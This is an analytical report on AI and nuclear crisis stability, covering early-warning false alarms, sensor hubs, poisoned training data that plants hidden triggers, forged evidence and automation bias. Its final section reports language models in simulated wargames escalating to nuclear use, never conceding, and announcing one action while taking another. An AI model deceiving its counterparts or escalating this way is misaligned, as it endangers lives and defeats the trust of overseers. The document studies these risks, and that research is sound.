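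Petrov's reasoning would also have been less useful against an intruder, because he was looking for a fault, not a deliberate deception. An intruder who knew what officers expected of a real attack could display five hundred missiles instead of five. A large number can also appear by accident, as it did in 1980 when the faulty chip displayed 2,020.

The same scepticism could also lead officers to dismiss a real attack. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates at a radar station in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft approaching and checked their equipment for faults. They reported the aircraft to headquarters, which told them the planes were friendly bombers. Minutes later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. War on the Rocks warns that an enemy could plant this kind of reassuring explanation, for instance by persuading officers that a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere was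 a meteorite. The enemy could also cause a series of false alarms beforehand to make officers reluctant to report a real attack.

### Many sensors and few hubs

Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the wargame study, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that the risk of tampering depends on the shape of the warning network. She describes a network as nodes joined by links. A network of many small nodes with several routes between them keeps working when some nodes fail. One built around a few large hubs is faster and easier to control, but it can collapse if a hub fails.

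For most of the nuclear age, warning of a missile launch came from a few satellites, so losing even one mattered. Digital sensors have since multiplied, and software can combine their data and discard readings that do not fit. To distort the overall picture, an intruder would have to break into many different kinds of sensor, each requiring its own exploit. If ten sensors each independently had a 5 percent chance of being under an intruder's control, the chance that most of them were would be less than 3 in a million.

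But all ten send their data to the same processing centre. If that centre also has a 5 percent chance of being under an intruder's control, the chance that someone could falsify the whole picture is 5 percent, however many sensors there are. Moving data into large shared databases, where AI can analyse them together, therefore makes the loss of any one sensor less serious but concentrates the danger. Schneider allows for two exceptions among the sensors, since one satellite may be the only source of a particular warning and many sensors from the same manufacturer may share a flaw.

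An intruder who shut down a hub's electricity or cooling would probably gain little, because such sites have backups. Tapping the cables and radio links is difficult and often requires physical access. Schneider considers false data the most dangerous method, because even small changes could lead operators to distrust everything coming from the hub, particularly if they do not understand the software that processes the data. An intruder might not need to invent an attack if letting officers discover one false track were enough to make them doubt the rest.

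It is less clear that general distrust would lead to nuclear use. In the formula, distrust makes every alarm weaker evidence of an attack, so it should make a launch on false warning less likely. In a note, Schneider also cites the wargame and past false alarms as evidence that people tend to be very cautious about nuclear warnings. But a government that no longer trusts its warning system when it shows no attack might put weapons on alert or predelegate launch authority, which would make an accidental launch more likely.

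Schneider expects the temptation to launch a deliberate first strike to be greatest when a nuclear network has a few central hubs and is separate from conventional systems, because an attacker can be more certain of what it is hitting. If the hubs also handle conventional operations, inadvertent escalation is the greater worry. The argument is theoretical, and Schneider does not test it; the real layout of these networks is secret. But its central point is hard to dispute, because in 1980 a single fault between NORAD and the other centres made false attacks appear on several screens while every sensor was working properly.

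### Warning software trained on simulated attacks

Early-warning systems already use a simple kind of AI. SIPRI (2024) describes rule-based software that identifies a missile launch and its path from sensor data and passes the result to people, who check it. Engineers wrote the rules, so they can usually trace an error to a particular rule. A deep learning model learns patterns from many examples, and its makers often cannot explain a specific result.

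Because there are no real examples of a large nuclear attack, Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, expects developers to train such models largely on synthetic data from simulated attacks. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) raises a similar problem for software that assesses a rival's behaviour. There have been few nuclear crises to learn from, and a system trained on other kinds of crisis could miss or misread the signals.

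Training data is less scarce for software that only has to recognise launches, because satellites and radars observe many real ones. But nobody has recorded hundreds of missiles rising together while the rival jams the sensors, so the software could learn about such an attack only from what its designers imagined.

Simulated attacks can fool people. On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded an exercise tape into the computer, according to press reports described by the National Security Archive. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, recounted that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, did not wake his wife when he heard the news because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour.

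Saltini illustrates the risk with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2029. An American warning model trained on synthetic data has never failed to detect a test launch. When it reports a barrage of missiles from Chinese submarines, there is no time for more checks, and the United States launches. The alarm turns out to be false, perhaps caused by strange weather and a submarine drill. The scenario leaves out the requirement for a second kind of sensor, so it does not predict how the present American system would behave.

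A good test record can mislead. Detecting every test launch is evidence that the detection rate, d, is high, but it isn't evidence about the false-alarm rate, f. To be 95 percent confident that false alarms occur on fewer than one night in a thousand, engineers would need about 3,000 nights without one under crisis-like conditions. If a model's false-alarm rate were 0.001 in simulations but 0.01 in a real war, a leader who relied on the simulations would think the alarm in the crisis example was 98 percent likely to be real, when the correct figure was 84 percent. Even a leader with secure forces might strike because of that mistake.

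Better software could also make warnings more reliable. Suppose machine learning of the kind Agahi describes cut the equipment's own false alarms by a factor of ten. On the ordinary night, a trusted alarm would then be right 91 percent of the time instead of 50. But if there were still a 5 percent chance of an intruder, it would be right only 16 percent of the time, up from 14. Once tampering is a serious possibility, it accounts for most false alarms, so making the equipment more accurate does little to help.

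Machine learning also gives an intruder new places to interfere. False inputs and corrupted training data could mislead a warning model, just as they could hide a launcher from image-recognition software. Saltini writes that a single altered training example can compromise a system, though that is probably a worst case for a model trained on many examples. Corrupted training data are worrying mainly because a model can learn to behave normally except when its input contains one unusual pattern. It would then pass every ordinary test until someone used the pattern.

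### Forged evidence and catalytic war

The intruder may belong to neither side in the crisis. During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a catalytic war between the United States and the Soviet Union. It never happened, and many came to consider the idea unworkable. *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) argues that AI is making such a war more plausible, because a group that could never build a nuclear weapon might still deceive a country that has one.

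Johnson's companion article for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes three ways this might happen, each ending with one side striking first. In the first, hackers attack two rival states at once and make each believe the other is responsible, which Johnson calls a double-sided catalytic attack. In the second, someone floods social media with false satellite images of one state's missile launchers on the move. In the third, a state hires hackers to fake a video of a rival's generals planning a first strike, and leaks it into the intelligence software of the country they appear to be targeting.

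The forgeries are more plausible than the strikes. A government that found such a video would check whether missiles were being readied, and could ask the other government about it. Johnson accepts that software might expose the fake or diplomats might resolve the confusion. Barrett cites earlier research that found terrorists were much less likely than other causes to set off a false alarm in an early-warning system.

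However, a forgery can make a false alarm more convincing even if it would persuade no one by itself. Suppose a video is ten times as likely to appear if a rival is planning an attack than if it is not. The video alone raises q only from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. But if an ordinary false alarm happens that night, the chance of attack appears to be 91 percent on a trusted channel, compared with 50 percent without the video, and 61 percent on a suspect one, compared with 14. A forger with no access to the warning system could therefore make its next false alarm more dangerous, provided the alarm came before anyone exposed the video.

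Officials have already reacted to false reports about nuclear weapons. In 2016 a website called AWD News claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel should remember that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and the exchange went no further. The article was crude and needed no AI. Asif's reply shows that a senior official may respond in public before checking a report, though ordering an attack would be a far more serious step.

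Forgeries are now much easier to make. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford, argues in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* that language models surpass every earlier method of mass-producing false text, and increasingly produce images and videos too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says AI-generated half-truths obscured India and Pakistan's view of each other during their fighting in May 2025. It also reports that someone used an imitation of the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to try to get information from other officials. Neither episode led to a nuclear confrontation.

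The forger may also be a party to the conflict. In October 2022 Russia claimed that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. Polina Sinovets, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), argues that this disinformation campaign risked a war between Russia and NATO. Western governments rejected the claim. International inspectors visited the Ukrainian sites Russia had named and found no sign of such work. The inspectors had several days, far more than anyone would have to check a report of missiles in flight.

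### Remedies and their limits

Independent channels are the most direct remedy, provided that they stay independent all the way to the person who decides. A satellite and a radar that report through the same computer form a single channel. After the false alarm of 1983, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that sunlight could not cause false readings in both at once. In June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. A simple direct feed from a few sensors could serve the same purpose against an intruder, because officers could compare the processed picture with data that had never passed through the hub. They would also need permission to act on any difference. In 1980, officers could already make part of that comparison, but their checklists had no way to record that they did not trust the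 display.

Provenance checks establish where information came from. A digital signature, for example, lets a command centre confirm that a message came from a particular radar and that nobody changed it on the way. Signatures would stop many forgeries, but they would not have helped Petrov, because his false alarm came from genuine images of sunlit clouds. They would not help either if an intruder controlled the sensor, or the hub that checks the signatures and then processes the data. Most genuine videos and news reports carry no signature, so a missing one proves little. Johnson suggests that governments could use social media as an independent check on their own assessments, but a forger could corrupt that source too by flooding it with false images.

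Schneider gives governments two ways to protect the hubs. They can build several with overlapping duties, so that leaders still have information if they lose or doubt one. This is safer but costs more and makes the network less efficient. Or they can keep a few hubs and defend them heavily, which is cheaper but relies on the defenders always succeeding. Nobody can prove that they will, so a suspicious leader may not be much reassured. Schneider also recommends keeping some operations manual. Saltini would go further and have all nine nuclear-armed states suspend the use of neural networks in critical parts of nuclear command until the technology is explainable. That would avoid the problems of synthetic training data, but it would also give up any reduction in false alarms that better software might bring.

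Governments can also look for weaknesses before a crisis. A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems for anything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. According to NTI, the US Congress ordered one in 2022 that covered warning systems as well as weapons and was meant to address dangers including false warning of an attack. The reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* stresses that a country can conduct a review without negotiating with anyone, and describes workshops on the idea with experts and officials from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan.

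Many traditional fail-safe measures, such as coded locks on weapons and the rule that no one may launch alone, are meant to stop an unauthorised person from firing. They would not stop a president deceived by a false warning, because the president's order would be valid and the crews would be right to obey it. A review that took tampering seriously would have to examine warning information as well as weapons, and test what officers do when two screens show conflicting information. An article in War on the Rocks proposes unannounced exercises that combine a cyberattack, false information and a simulated strike.

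AI makes such reviews harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that earlier reviews could assume systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but that both assumptions may be false for AI. A review completed in 2024 could not have examined a model the military installed in 2026, or an update to it the following month. A rival also cannot know what a secret review found. Such a review may make a government's warnings more trustworthy and its leaders calmer, but the rival will still have to judge for itself how those leaders would react to a false alarm.

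## How leaders weigh information under time pressure and with machine advice

A leader in a crisis rarely sees raw data. Before a warning reaches a president or a commander, staff and software have discarded most of the available information, condensed the rest and turned it into a few choices. Any of these steps can mislead a leader, even when every sensor works and no one has infiltrated the network. A shorter deadline makes all of them harder to do well.

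### From raw reports to a few options

Staff or software must first decide which reports to pass on, often by setting a minimum confidence level. That level can matter more than how fast they work. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early accounts that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide on a strike in Gaza were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of the software reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. If so, raising those levels might have changed more than giving the operators more time.

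A shorter deadline makes this filtering more likely to miss contradictory evidence. Suppose 600 reports arrive during a hypothetical crisis, and six of them contradict the staff's view that the rival is preparing to attack. Five analysts who need two minutes per report can read 150 in an hour. If they pick reports at random, there is an 82 percent chance that someone reads at least one of the six. If they have only ten minutes, they can read 25, and the chance falls to 23 percent. Real analysts would probably do worse, because they would open the reports that looked most urgent, and a report that nothing unusual is happening rarely looks urgent. Software could go through all 600, but if it ranked them by how closely they matched a known pattern of attack, it would put the six at the bottom.

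Summarising, the next step, can remove the detail that would have made a reader suspicious. In the spring of 2026, during the war on Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

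Officials called off the operation after looking at the underlying intelligence, when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board the ship. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the episode "almost started a war", though that may be an exaggeration. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The error probably spread because readers of a standard report expect an analyst to have weighed the evidence. They could not see from the familiar format that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

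Finally, staff turn the assessment into options. A president with about seven minutes left after a briefing can realistically choose only among plans that officers wrote long before the crisis, so the decision depends heavily on what they included. In conventional war, the options can be newer because software assembles them during the fighting. Kahn and colleagues write that the Maven system reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. That saves wasted time, but it also removes some of the time in which someone could object.

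### Fast thinking and four biases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided thinking into two kinds. System 1 is quick and effortless and relies on feelings and familiar patterns, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (2026), Rose McDermott, a political psychologist at Brown University, applies this distinction to nuclear crises. She argues that leaders are least likely to think slowly when they most need to, because threat, uncertainty and lack of time all push people towards quick judgments.

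McDermott acknowledges that quick judgments are often good. Petrov judged, with little calculation, that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. But intuition improves with practice and feedback, and no leader has had either in a nuclear war. McDermott describes four biases that could be especially harmful in these conditions.

Overconfidence means being more confident than accurate. It arises partly because people find it easier to think of reasons they are right than reasons they are wrong. In an experimental wargame that McDermott helped to run, more overconfident players were also more likely to attack. Leaders can protect their confidence by avoiding people who challenge it. Cyrus Vance, Jimmy Carter's secretary of state, opposed the failed 1980 mission to rescue American hostages in Iran while Carter was still considering it. McDermott writes that Carter grew frustrated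 and held the decisive meetings when Vance could not attend.

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take and what it will cost. McDermott gives the example of Vladimir Putin, who expected in 2022 that Russia would win its war in Ukraine in three days. In a faster crisis, a leader with the same bias might order a limited strike, believing it would end the fighting before the rival could respond.

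The illusion of validity makes people too sure of a prediction when the evidence fits a coherent story. In a 1989 study by the psychologist Scott Plous, people judged a nuclear war that followed a conflict between NATO and the Soviet Union to be more likely than a nuclear war of any kind, even though the second includes the first. Knowing a leader personally can provide such a story. In late 2025 Donald Trump said Chinese military exercises around Taiwan did not worry him because he had a great relationship with Xi Jinping. A friendly relationship with a leader is weak evidence of what that leader's forces are doing, though the exercises may well have been routine. Software that writes fluent summaries could strengthen this bias by making scattered reports read like a single story.

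The prominence effect arises when people need to justify a choice: the aim that is easiest to defend, usually the safety of their own people, outweighs everything else, including very large harm to others. McDermott cites the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq in 2003, which presented the war as self-defence against weapons of mass destruction. This shows how leaders can persuade a public, which is not quite the same as showing a bias in their own thinking.

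McDermott chose all of these cases knowing how they turned out, which weakens them as evidence because many leaders have been confident and right. She also argues that the biases are most dangerous in personal dictatorships because advisers are afraid to disagree. This is plausible, but the article does not compare how such regimes and others behaved in crises. The evidence on the prominence effect is stronger because researchers have tested something close to it in experiments on nuclear use.

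### How the options change the choice

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024, with about equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Participants read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States was going to win, then chose between continuing the war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to end it quickly. The bomb would kill 100,000 civilians in one group's scenario and 2 million in the other's. The number of American troops expected to die if the war continued ranged from 100 to 40,000, and some participants saw no number.

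Predicted American deaths had a large effect on support for a strike. When the article gave no number for them, 13.8 percent supported the smaller strike and 14.8 percent the larger one. When it predicted 40,000, support rose to 50 percent for the smaller strike and 35.9 percent for the larger. Iranian deaths had much less effect. Averaged over the versions, support for the larger strike was only four percentage points lower, although it would kill twenty times as many people. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to psychic numbing, in which people's feelings about deaths grow more slowly than the number of deaths.

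Later in the survey, everyone chose again, this time from the same three options: the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike.

| Strike the group saw first | Support for a strike, first choice | Support for either strike, second choice | Of which, smaller strike | Of which, larger strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% | 28.2% | 4.0% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% | 34.9% | 5.1% |

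In the second group, support for using a nuclear weapon rose by more than 12 points once a smaller strike was available. One participant who switched called it "kind of like a bargain". Part of this rise needs no psychological explanation, since someone could consistently reject killing 2 million people and accept killing 100,000. But the researchers had assigned people to the groups at random, and both groups ended with the same three options, so total support should have been about the same in each if preferences were fixed. It was nearly 8 points higher in the second group, which had considered the larger strike first. That group may have found the smaller strike more acceptable by comparison, or people in the first group may have been reluctant to accept a strike they had already turned down.

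Adding the larger strike to the first group's options barely changed total support, so including a terrible option doesn't automatically make a slightly less terrible one attractive. The order in which people see the options also seems to matter, and the officer or program preparing a briefing controls that order.

Slovic and colleagues recommend that every set of nuclear options include genuine non-nuclear ones. This is sensible, but it would not have prevented the effect they found, because a non-nuclear option, the ground war, was available throughout their experiment. They also recommend structured dissent and guaranteed time to deliberate, neither of which the experiment tested.

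The participants were members of the public with no advisers, no deadline and no responsibility for the result, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Few teams used nuclear weapons in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, where the rival could retaliate. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a real president would choose a strike. The differences between groups are more informative because they show that how officials present a decision can change the answer even when every number in the briefing is correct.

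### Slovic and Lin on overload

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who led the survey, and Herbert Lin draw on these experiments in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026. They argue that today's AI could contribute to a nuclear war just by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can take them in, even if it never launches a weapon, recommends a strike or makes a mistake. Leaders would then concentrate on what is vivid and immediate, such as stopping an attack or saving troops. The later consequences of nuclear war, such as ruined harvests and mass starvation, would be too remote to carry much weight.

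Slovic and Lin give the example of an AI that correctly detects a rival's mobile missile launchers moving. A worried official, unsure what this means, sees it as possible preparation for an attack. More accurate software would not help here, because the report is true and the official misinterprets it. Slovic and Lin also expect AI to speed up spirals of escalation, such as the one in Johnson's Taiwan scenario. Each side would have less time to consider a harmless explanation before the next alarming report arrived.

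The argument's best-supported claim is that accurate information is not enough. The survey participants had clear casualty figures but still responded weakly to a twentyfold difference in them. The claims about overload and speed go beyond that evidence. The survey involved no AI, no flood of reports and no rival who could respond, so it cannot show that more or faster information makes leaders escalate. An overwhelmed leader might instead delay, or ask for everything to be rechecked. In the case of the Chinese ship, a false report moved quickly, but people still stopped to examine it. One near miss doesn't settle the question, especially since boarding a ship allows more time for checking than a missile warning does.

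### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's sound advice, is called algorithm aversion.

People have died both when crews relied too heavily on automated systems and when they rejected correct information from them. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to errors in the automated tracking and identification systems and partly to an established habit of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's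 Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to test how readily people defer to a machine. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an adversary's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which these features were partly or fully hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received a second opinion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some participants heard that the adviser had completed extensive testing and training, while others heard that the testing and training were still under way. The advice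 was right or wrong at random.

In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. People were also about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in harder rounds. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to measuring time pressure, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the two effects cannot be separated.

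Changing an answer may be a reasonable choice rather than a sign of bias. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the average participant was right only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Someone that unsure has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested adviser. Because the advice was random, it should have contradicted the participant's first answer in about half the rounds. If people switched only when it did, they accepted the advice in a little under half of those disagreements, so they did not trust it blindly.

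Kahn and colleagues addressed part of this problem by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias itself in easier rounds where the AI contradicted participants who could have checked the answer against a guide. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of these rounds. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less prone to such errors.

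The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. They also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, as these switching rates show.

| Adviser | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human | 6.1% | 11.1% |

(The study's summary tables give higher overall rates, of 14 percent for the cadets and 23 percent for the public, but the gap between the groups is similar.)

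Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference between cadets and the public, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets also had less reason to change their answers, because they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. They took the survey three years after the public did, when ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and 55 percent of those invited did not complete it. The finding that cadets were sensitive to testing is more convincing, because it compares cadets with other cadets.

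Cadets in their early twenties differ from the officers who would assess a missile warning, and even more from a president. Kahn and colleagues describe the research on military users as limited. They cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military participants trusted AI in theory but took a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and supervise it. People's survey answers about software may also differ from how they act after it has been right hundreds of times. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Operators of a warning system that almost never fails could therefore be the least prepared for a failure.

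### When the leader suspects tampering

None of these participants had reason to think that an enemy had corrupted the advice. A leader who suspects an intruder has to decide which sources still deserve trust. The leader might discount everything, fall back on existing beliefs about the rival, or rely heavily on a favourite source, such as a trusted general or an intelligence service that was right last time.

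The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new evidence to what they already believe, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous. This is often reasonable, because nobody can interpret a report without some idea of how the world works. A government with good grounds for thinking its neighbour peaceful should not change its mind because of one strange radar track. Jervis also found that leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is, so they may mistake an accident for part of a plot.

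A rational leader who discounts every source can only fall back on prior beliefs. The greater danger is that beliefs about the rival determine which evidence looks corrupt. Suppose an alarming intercept and a reassuring radar picture arrive together, and security staff report that an intruder may have reached one of the two systems. A leader who thinks the rival is aggressive will tend to suspect the radar, while one who thinks it is cautious will tend to suspect the intercept. Each may then treat the remaining source as independent confirmation of the original belief, even though that belief was the reason for trusting it. Two leaders with the same information could therefore become more certain of opposite conclusions.

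Neither experiment tested whether suspected tampering makes people cling to a favoured source or to their view of the rival. The cadets gave less weight to an adviser that was still in testing, which is a mild form of discounting a doubtful source, but the public did not. The wargame teams that knew about a weakness in their nuclear command system generally became more cautious, but that weakness threatened their ability to launch, and they did not have to choose between conflicting warnings. A direct test would give officials two conflicting reports, tell half the officials that an intruder might have altered one, and compare which report they believed with their earlier view of the rival.

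### Software that shows doubt

The same software that narrows a leader's view could also widen it. Among the 600 reports, it could search for the six that contradict the staff's view and put them at the top. It could list gaps in the evidence, such as a base that no satellite has photographed since morning. It could label each statement as coming from a person who read the original evidence or from a model. Such a label on the report about the Chinese ship might have prompted someone to check it before any aircraft took off.

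Dissent is harder to arrange with people than with a program. McDermott notes that groups often sideline a designated devil's advocate, and that advisers to a dictator may fear for their lives. A program could always set out the case against the favoured option without the career risk a human adviser faces, and a leader could not exclude it by scheduling the meeting for a day when it was unavailable. The leader could still ignore it or have someone switch it off.

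The aircraft experiments offer modest support for telling people when a machine's advice is uncertain. Telling cadets that an adviser was still in testing nearly halved how often they followed it, but the same warning made almost no difference to young members of the public. A statement of reliability may therefore help people who have learned how to use it. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which the most effective designs made users check the output themselves. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

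Others expect the software to make matters worse. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that decision-support systems may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force. McDermott thinks that handing decisions to AI would repeat human errors on a larger scale, because the models are trained on human decisions. However, she supports using AI in simulations so that leaders can rehearse, and recommends checklists that make leaders consider other explanations before authorising a launch. She points to hospitals, where checklists have saved many lives. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because surgical teams use their checklists every day and learn from the results.

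Checking also takes time, which is the objection Amoroso and colleagues raise to missile-warning software. In a conventional crisis lasting days, a leader can read a page of contrary evidence and have staff follow it up. A president with a few minutes may have time for only one line on why the warning could be wrong, so staff would need to decide in advance what that line should contain. A statement that no radar has yet confirmed the launch would probably be more useful than a percentage, because the president would then know what to wait for.

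## What language models recommend in simulated crises

An officer with a few minutes to prepare a briefing might ask a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, what the country's leader should do. No public record shows what a model has recommended in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers test models in simulated crises, where the models play a country's leader or advise one. Results range from almost no nuclear use to a launch every time, sometimes with the same model.

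### Early wargames and comparisons with people

In January 2024 Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation one model ran eight invented countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model escalated at first, none de-escalated later, and sudden jumps in escalation followed no predictable pattern. The most aggressive was a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training on human ratings of its answers. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 later models in 2025.

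Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national-security experts the same crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

A newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six models with students instead of experts. The models received the briefings and options from four classroom exercises on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. In the first round, they chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 percent, about what random choice would produce with three to six options per decision. All six models chose more severe actions in the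 second round, yet their explanations mostly stressed stability and cooperation. A leader who read only the explanations might not notice how much more severe the advice had become.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Most of these tests were short or gave the players little reason to remember what a rival had done. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built longer games in which reputation mattered. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, fear of a first strike and a threat to overthrow the government.

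Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A full conventional assault scored 80, a nuclear strike on a military target 450 and a threat to destroy cities 850. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

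At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one aimed at military targets, in 95 percent of games and threatened cities in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 percent of actions. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear moves only a quarter of the time.

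The percentage of games that included nuclear use makes it look more routine than it was. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a 2026 critique on the online forum LessWrong, notes that even the most aggressive model chose a nuclear strike in at most 11 percent of its actions. Small chances add up over a long game, so a model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon each turn would use one in about a third of 20-turn games.

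### Deception and reputation

The models' actions often differed from their announcements. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude benefited most from its pattern. It did what it had announced for 84 percent of low-level moves, but in the middle of the escalation ladder it went further than announced in 70 percent of cases. Opponents could see this record but still failed to adjust. Payne told Axios that it was surprising how easily the models said one thing and did another (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026).

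GPT-5.2 gained a reputation for restraint, which its opponents exploited by escalating. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes near the end, just after Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional forces. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 turning its reputation into a weapon, but the model gave simpler reasons: it was losing territory, the only measure of victory, and had almost run out of turns. The surprise may have resulted from a late change of course rather than a plan.

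Some of the apparent personality also came from the instructions. Gemini wrote that it used unpredictability deliberately, but the profile of the leader it was playing listed "unpredictable" and "cunning" among his traits. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role. That is a good reason to think the models really differ, but it doesn't show that their accounts of their own motives are accurate.

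### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario ended after 12 to 20 turns and the side with more territory won. The win counts in the table exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action score, no deadline | Average action score, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
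| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17 percent of games without one. On the last turn of the race for minerals, it wrote that a nuclear strike was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude and Gemini were already aggressive and hardly changed. Claude won less often, mainly because GPT-5.2 had become more aggressive.

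The two sets of games differed in their wording as well as the deadline. In the scenario about a feared first strike, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the one about regime survival they were told to consider all options, including nuclear ones. None of the scenarios without a deadline used such strong wording. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story around it. Earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, which did not enforce the deadline, offer a fairer comparison. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 held back in those rounds, but he gives no figures.

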